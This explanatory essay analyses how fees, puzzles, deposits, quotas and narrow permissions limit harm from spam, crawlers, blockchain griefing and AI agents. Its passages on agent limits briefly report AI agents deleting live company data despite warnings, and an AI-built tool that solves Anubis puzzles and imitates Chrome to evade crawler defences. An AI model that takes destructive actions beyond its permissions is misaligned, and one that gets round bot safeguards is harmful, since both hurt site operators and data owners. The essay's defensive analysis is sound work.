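Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because defenders can't yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Permissions are probably part of the reason. An agent that repairs a company's systems needs permission to change them, so it could also make a mistake like the ones at SaaStr and PocketOS. An attacker has much less to lose if an agent breaks something.

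## Ways to raise the cost or cap the harm, and how well they work

People who run an email service, a website or a blockchain can't control the price of AI models, but they can decide how much money or effort a request takes and how much damage it can do. Computer scientists have proposed ways to do this since at least 1992, though calculations show that some of them work less well than they first appear to.

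### Making attackers share the loss

In the blockchain that Buterin describes, someone who controls half of the validators can exclude everyone else's messages and lose nothing. He proposes paying everyone less when messages are missing. If only 90% of the validators' messages get through, each validator that took part earns 90% of the normal reward.

Suppose 100 validators normally earn $100 each, and an attacker who controls 50 of them silences ten of the others. The ten victims lose $100 each, or $1,000 in total, and the 40 bystanders lose $10 each, or $400. The attacker's 50 validators also lose $10 each, or $500. The griefing factor, which is the others' losses divided by the attacker's, is therefore $1,400/$500 = 2.8. It would be infinite if the attacker lost nothing.

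| Validators silenced | Attacker's loss | Everyone else's loss | Griefing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $149 | 2.98 |
| 10 | $500 | $1,400 | 2.8 |
| 50 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 2 |

An attacker who controls half of the validators and silences a fraction *x* of the total has a griefing factor of 3 − 2*x*. The penalty applies to everyone, so nobody has to identify the attacker or prove bad intent.

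The main objection to the new rule is that it lets a single validator harm the others by switching off its computer. Under the old rule, a crash hurt only the validator's owner. Under the new one, the owner loses $100 and the other 99 validators lose $1 each, a harm-to-cost ratio of about 1. The rule removes a very cheap attack that needs half of the validators but adds a fairly expensive one that needs only one.

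A more generous rule would pay the silenced validators the same reduced reward as everyone else. With ten silenced, all 100 would earn $90. The attacker would lose $500 in total and the other validators together would lose $500, a ratio of 1. But a validator that switched off its computer would lose only $1 while the others together lost $99, a ratio of 99. Validators would also be tempted to stop doing the work, since they would earn almost as much without it.

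Even a factor of 3 can make it profitable to drive rivals out under some reward rules. Ethereum nevertheless uses a version of the idea. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to the blockchain, validators' rewards rise and fall with total participation, and the need to defend against discouragement attacks shaped several parts of Ethereum's design.

### When nobody can tell who is at fault

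A blockchain cannot distinguish a crash from an attack, or a message its sender held back from one its recipient ignored. Blockchain designers call the second ambiguity "speaker–listener equivalence". It is why Alice's and Bob's griefing factors were reciprocals in the example of the late message. In *The Triangle of Harm*, Buterin responds to it by penalising both sides.

*An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* finds the problem in Ethereum. Validators send votes on the latest block, and the producer of the next block includes them. A validator earns the part of the reward for voting on the latest block only if the vote appears in the next block. If the vote is missing, the validator may have sent it late or the producer may have left it out.

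For each vote it includes, the producer earns about one-seventh of what the voter earns. Suppose a vote is worth 7 cents to the voter and 1 cent to the producer. Counting only the losses of these two parties, a producer who leaves the vote out has a griefing factor of 7, while a voter who deliberately sends it late has a factor of 1/7. A designer could make both factors 1 by making both parties lose the same amount, but can't bring both below 1.

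Ethereum also limits the damage by having a different participant produce each block, so a hostile producer can usually delay a vote by only one block. If the next producer includes the vote, the voter can still earn the parts of the reward that have deadlines of 5 and 32 blocks' worth of time.

Better evidence can show who is at fault. Suppose an AI agent books a table with a $20 deposit, and the restaurant reports that nobody came. The restaurant may be lying to keep the deposit, or the guest may be lying to get it back. If guests scan a code at the door, the booking service can settle most of these disputes and charge only the side at fault.

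### Capping the size of a reply

In some denial-of-service attacks, the attacker sends someone else's server a short request with the victim's address as the return address, and the server sends its much longer reply to the victim. If a 100-byte request produces a 5,000-byte reply, the amplification factor is 50.

QUIC, a protocol that many web browsers use to connect to websites, caps this factor. IETF's *RFC 9000*, the standard that defines it, lets a server send at most three times as much data as it has received from an address until it has verified that address. The client's first message must be at least 1,200 bytes, padded if necessary, and a server that receives a message of that minimum size can send up to 3,600 bytes before the client responds. An attacker who gives a false return address never receives the server's reply, and so can't send the response that would lift the limit.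 A server can also send a short code first and wait for the client to return it.

In *A Study of Deployed Defenses Against Reflected Amplification Attacks in QUIC*, Buchet and Pelsser (2025) tested whether servers obey this rule. In March 2024, they sent requests to about 450,000 servers with older IPv4 internet addresses and 2.9 million with newer IPv6 addresses. They gave the address of a second computer of their own as the return address and measured what arrived there.

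About 20% of the IPv4 servers exceeded the limit, while most of the IPv6 servers complied. The average amplification was only 2.4 for IPv4 and 0.6 for IPv6, far below that of the most effective attacks of this type. This is good evidence that a cap can keep the ratio low even when some servers don't comply. But the cap limits only the data received per unit sent, so an attacker with ten times the bandwidth can still do ten times the harm.

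Some servers break the rule because their security certificates, which prove a website's identity, don't fit into 3,600 bytes. When Buchet and Pelsser wrote, engineers were discussing a limit of five. A strict limit also slows honest users. iroh's *Address validation tokens*, by a developer of networking software, gives the example of a server on the other side of the world, where waiting for an extra exchange of messages increases the delay from 250 to 500 milliseconds. The server can avoid this by giving a verified visitor a token to show next time.

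A similar cap would suit an agent's email account. The agent could send a stranger one message but no follow-up until the stranger replied. It could still waste five minutes of that person's time, but it couldn't do so every day.

### Postage paid in computing time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring senders to do a small amount of computing for each email. The proposal was a response to one of them returning from a short holiday to 241 messages. They rejected charging ordinary postage because they didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp.

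The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address, so it can't reuse the answer for another recipient. If a puzzle takes 10 seconds to solve, a computer can send at most 8,640 emails a day. The recipient's computer needs perhaps a hundredth of a second to check the answer. Adam Back independently invented a similar system called hashcash, in which the sender's computer tries one number after another until a standard calculation gives a result starting with enough zeros.

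Dwork and Naor also planned exemptions. People could accept mail from friends without requiring them to solve a puzzle. Conference organisers could pay an authority to approve a bulk mailing, and the authority could pass the money on to the recipients.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to prevent spam. They considered a spammer who buys computers and one who hijacks other people's.

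A purchased computer cost up to $1 a day to own and run, and they assumed that the spammer wanted to earn another $1 from it. If advertisers paid a tenth of a cent per email, as they once had, 2,000 emails a day would be enough. To prevent more than that, each puzzle must take 43 seconds. For a spammer with a million stolen computers, limiting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle of almost six minutes. Laurie and Clayton then used an internet provider's records to see how many of its customers sent too much email to keep up:

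| Spammer's computers | Emails allowed per computer per day | Time per puzzle | Honest senders affected, judged by daily email | Judged by hourly email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 0.62% | 5% |
| Stolen | 250 | 346 seconds | 1.56% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because many people switched on their computers, sent several emails at once and switched the computers off again, while spammers could run theirs all day. At 346 seconds per puzzle, the average computer, which sent about 60 emails a day, would have to work for almost six hours a day to send them.

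A spammer who uses stolen computers doesn't pay for the computing, so computational puzzles hardly raise his cost per email, though they do limit how many he can send. The puzzles also add to the harm, because the computers' owners pay for the electricity.

Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* suggested requiring puzzles only for messages that a spam filter suspects. Suppose an honest business sends 300 emails a day and the filter wrongly suspects 1% of them. With the six-minute puzzle, the business would need about 17 minutes of computing a day instead of 29 hours. This works only if the filter recognises most of the spam, which may be harder when an agent writes each message differently.

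### Puzzles for web crawlers

The idea has returned as a defence against crawlers. Anubis is a free program that makes a visitor's browser solve a hashcash-style puzzle before opening a website. Its supporters argue that the computation is marginal for one person but prohibitive for a company that visits millions of sites, according to a 404 Media article excerpted in Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. The article also describes Anubis as a fairly good solution in practice.

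In *Anubis* (2025), Ormandy calculated how much computing it takes to solve the puzzle. At the default setting, a computer needs about 65,536 attempts, and the solution gives access to the site for a week. A small cloud computer that Google provides for free could make about 2 million attempts per second. Ormandy assumed that 11,508 websites used Anubis, one for each person who had starred it on GitHub. The free computer could solve the puzzles for all of them in about six minutes.

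At that speed, it would need less than nine hours a week for a million websites, so the supporters' argument about computing costs is wrong at the default setting. Each additional zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder, but also makes people with old phones wait 16 times as long.

Anubis may still stop crawlers whose programmers haven't written code to solve the puzzle. That code only has to be written once, and writing it is getting easier. Zakaria (2026) had an AI model write a tool that solves the puzzle or, failing that, opens the page in a real browser. Car thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way around engine immobilisers, but a bypass for a website can spread much faster than one for a car.

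### Charging for the harm

Unlike a puzzle, which wastes computing time, a payment can compensate the person who bears the cost. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, introduced "pay per crawl", which lets a website quote AI crawlers a price for each page. The crawler that downloaded 73 terabytes from Read the Docs cost the site about 7 cents per gigabyte. A charge of that size would have covered the expense and probably alerted the crawler's owner to the repeated downloads.

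However, a website can only charge a crawler that it recognises. Zakaria's tool imitates the technical signature of the Chrome browser, so a website might take it for an ordinary visitor. Charges will probably work best with companies that identify themselves, which may not be the companies that cause the most trouble.

Economists have recommended charges equal to the harm since Arthur Pigou's work in the 1920s. If the one-cent message that takes five minutes to read carried a $2.50 tax, equal to the recipient's loss, a selfish sender would send it only if it was worth more than $2.51 to him. The tax would stop junk mail without stopping a valuable job offer, but somebody has to measure the harm. If recipients report their own losses and also receive the tax, they have a reason to exaggerate how much time they lost.

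In a simulation, the developer can calculate the harm an agent does to others and subtract it from that agent's reward as a tax. In Harvest, an agent gives up 1 point to fine another agent 50, so with the tax it would lose 51. Selfish agents would have no reason to fine rivals to get more apples, but they would also have no reason to punish overharvesting. A better tax would credit them for the apples that a fine saved, but the developer would have to estimate how many apples would have grown without the fine.

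### Deposits

A refundable deposit charges only people whose actions turn out to be harmful. Suppose someone who emails a stranger puts down $1 and loses it if the stranger marks the message as unwanted. A sender loses 5 cents per message on average if 5% of recipients mark his messages as unwanted, while a spammer loses 80 cents if 80% do.

Blockchains use much larger deposits to keep validators honest. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, published by the crypto investor a16z crypto, argues that systems are vulnerable to bribery without deposits that validators can lose, and that such deposits make a system's security measurable. If a validator would lose $1,000 by cheating, a $500 bribe isn't enough.

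But someone can still treat the deposit as the price of causing trouble. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* describes public lists on blockchains where anybody can challenge a new entry by putting down a deposit. If the challenge fails, the challenger loses the deposit, but the entry is still delayed until the decision. Suppose the deposit is $100 and a week's delay costs the applicant $1,000. The griefing factor is 10, even though the system correctly rejects the challenge and punishes the challenger. It falls to 9 if the applicant receives the deposit as compensation.

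### Limits on what an agent can do

A quota or a narrow permission works whether or not the agent takes it into account, unlike a charge or an instruction. SaaStr gave Replit's agent eleven warnings, but they didn't protect the company's database. The agent now gets a read-only copy, a safeguard that doesn't depend on warnings.

A spending limit also caps the harm. If each one-cent message does $2.50 of harm, a $5 budget allows up to $1,250 of harm. A request that deletes data may do millions of times more harm than it costs, so almost any useful budget would allow too much harm, and narrow permissions are a better protection.

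Strict quotas can also stop useful work. If reports to the curl project had kept arriving at their spring rate, its refusal to accept any in July would have spared the maintainers about 30 reports but delayed the reporting of about five genuine vulnerabilities.

Asking a person to confirm each action takes time too. If an agent performs 1,000 actions a day and each takes 10 seconds to check, the person needs nearly three hours a day and will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. If only 20 of those actions are hard to reverse, checking just those takes a little over three minutes.

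The request for confirmation also has to go to the person who would bear the loss. The agent that wiped its email setup in the live test by Shapira and colleagues got this wrong.

An undo window avoids most of these interruptions, because a person has to act only when something goes wrong. If Railway's 48-hour window had covered deletions made through the API, PocketOS could have reversed its deletion within minutes. Email needs a delay before sending instead, because a stranger can't get back five minutes spent reading a message. These are single incidents, so they can't show how often such limits prevent a loss or how much useful work the limits delay.

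### Higher costs for everyone else

A fee or fine can make the behaviour it targets more common, as a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed did among some of the AI models that chose printer toner. Okamoto and colleagues compared that result to Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), which followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres began to fine parents about $3 for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled over the following weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

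The likely explanation is that the fine replaced the embarrassment of keeping a teacher waiting. Suppose a parent would pay $10 to avoid that embarrassment. If a $3 fine makes lateness feel like a service the parent has paid for, the embarrassment goes away and only the $3 is left to discourage lateness. A fine of $30 would probably have worked better, but the experiment didn't test larger fines.

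Fees can also exclude honest people who have little money. A $1 charge per message is trivial for a company but not for a student who writes to 50 employers. Puzzles have the same effect on people with slow computers. A free allowance of a few messages a day would help, though spammers could then open many accounts to collect it.

A rich attacker who needs to send only one message may hardly notice a fee per message. A $1 fee won't deter someone who wants to send the police a false accusation. When an attack needs many messages, the fee reduces how many even a rich attacker can send for the same money. If each message already costs 1 cent, $10,000 buys a million messages, and adding a $1 fee cuts that to about 9,900.

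A fee to contact the police would also discourage witnesses. Any measure that makes it harder or more expensive to harm others can also make it harder or more expensive to complain or punish, and in the public goods experiments cooperation fell as punishment became less effective. A complaint system can reduce this problem by refunding the fee for complaints made in good faith, even mistaken ones. Someone still has to judge what counts as good faith, and people who can't afford to wait for the refund may stay silent.

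### Three measures for one email tool

Suppose an email tool for AI agents charges 1 cent per message, and each useless message wastes $2.50 of the recipient's time. Three customers have $100 each in their accounts:

- A charity's agent sends 40 messages a day to strangers, and 5% of them are unwanted.
- A company's faulty agent tries to send 5,000 useless messages overnight.
- An attacker wants to waste as much of other people's time as possible in one day, and can open extra accounts for $2 each.

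The tool's owner considers charging 25 cents for each message to a stranger, limiting each account to 50 strangers a day, or requiring a $1 deposit. The sender gets the deposit back after a day unless the recipient objects, and 80% of people who receive useless messages object.

| Measure | Extra cost to the charity per day | Harm done by the faulty agent | Harm done by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
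| None | $0 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| 25-cent fee | $10 | $960 | $960 |
| Quota of 50 | $0 | $125 | $5,000 |
| $1 deposit | $2 | About $250 | About $250 |

The fee stops the faulty agent only because its account runs out of money after 384 messages. If the company had given it unlimited credit, the agent would have sent all 5,000 messages, and the company would have found a $1,300 bill in the morning.

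The quota is the best protection against the faulty agent and costs the charity nothing. But the attacker can spend the $100 on 40 accounts and send 2,000 messages. A patient attacker doesn't need extra accounts, because one account can send 50 messages every day and the quota leaves the ratio of harm to cost at 250.

The deposit works best against the attacker, who can afford only 99 messages that day. The charity loses $2 a day and has $40 tied up. But if recipients can keep the deposits, some will claim them dishonestly. If 30% did, the charity would lose $12 a day, more than the fee would cost it. The tool's owner could prevent this by giving forfeited deposits to somebody else.

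A sensible owner would combine the quota with the deposit. The faulty agent would then do $125 of harm and the attacker about $240, while the charity would pay the same as with the deposit alone. The attacker's figure assumes he spends his own money. If he breaks into other customers' accounts, he spends their deposits, and the quota limits him to 50 messages a day from each stolen account.
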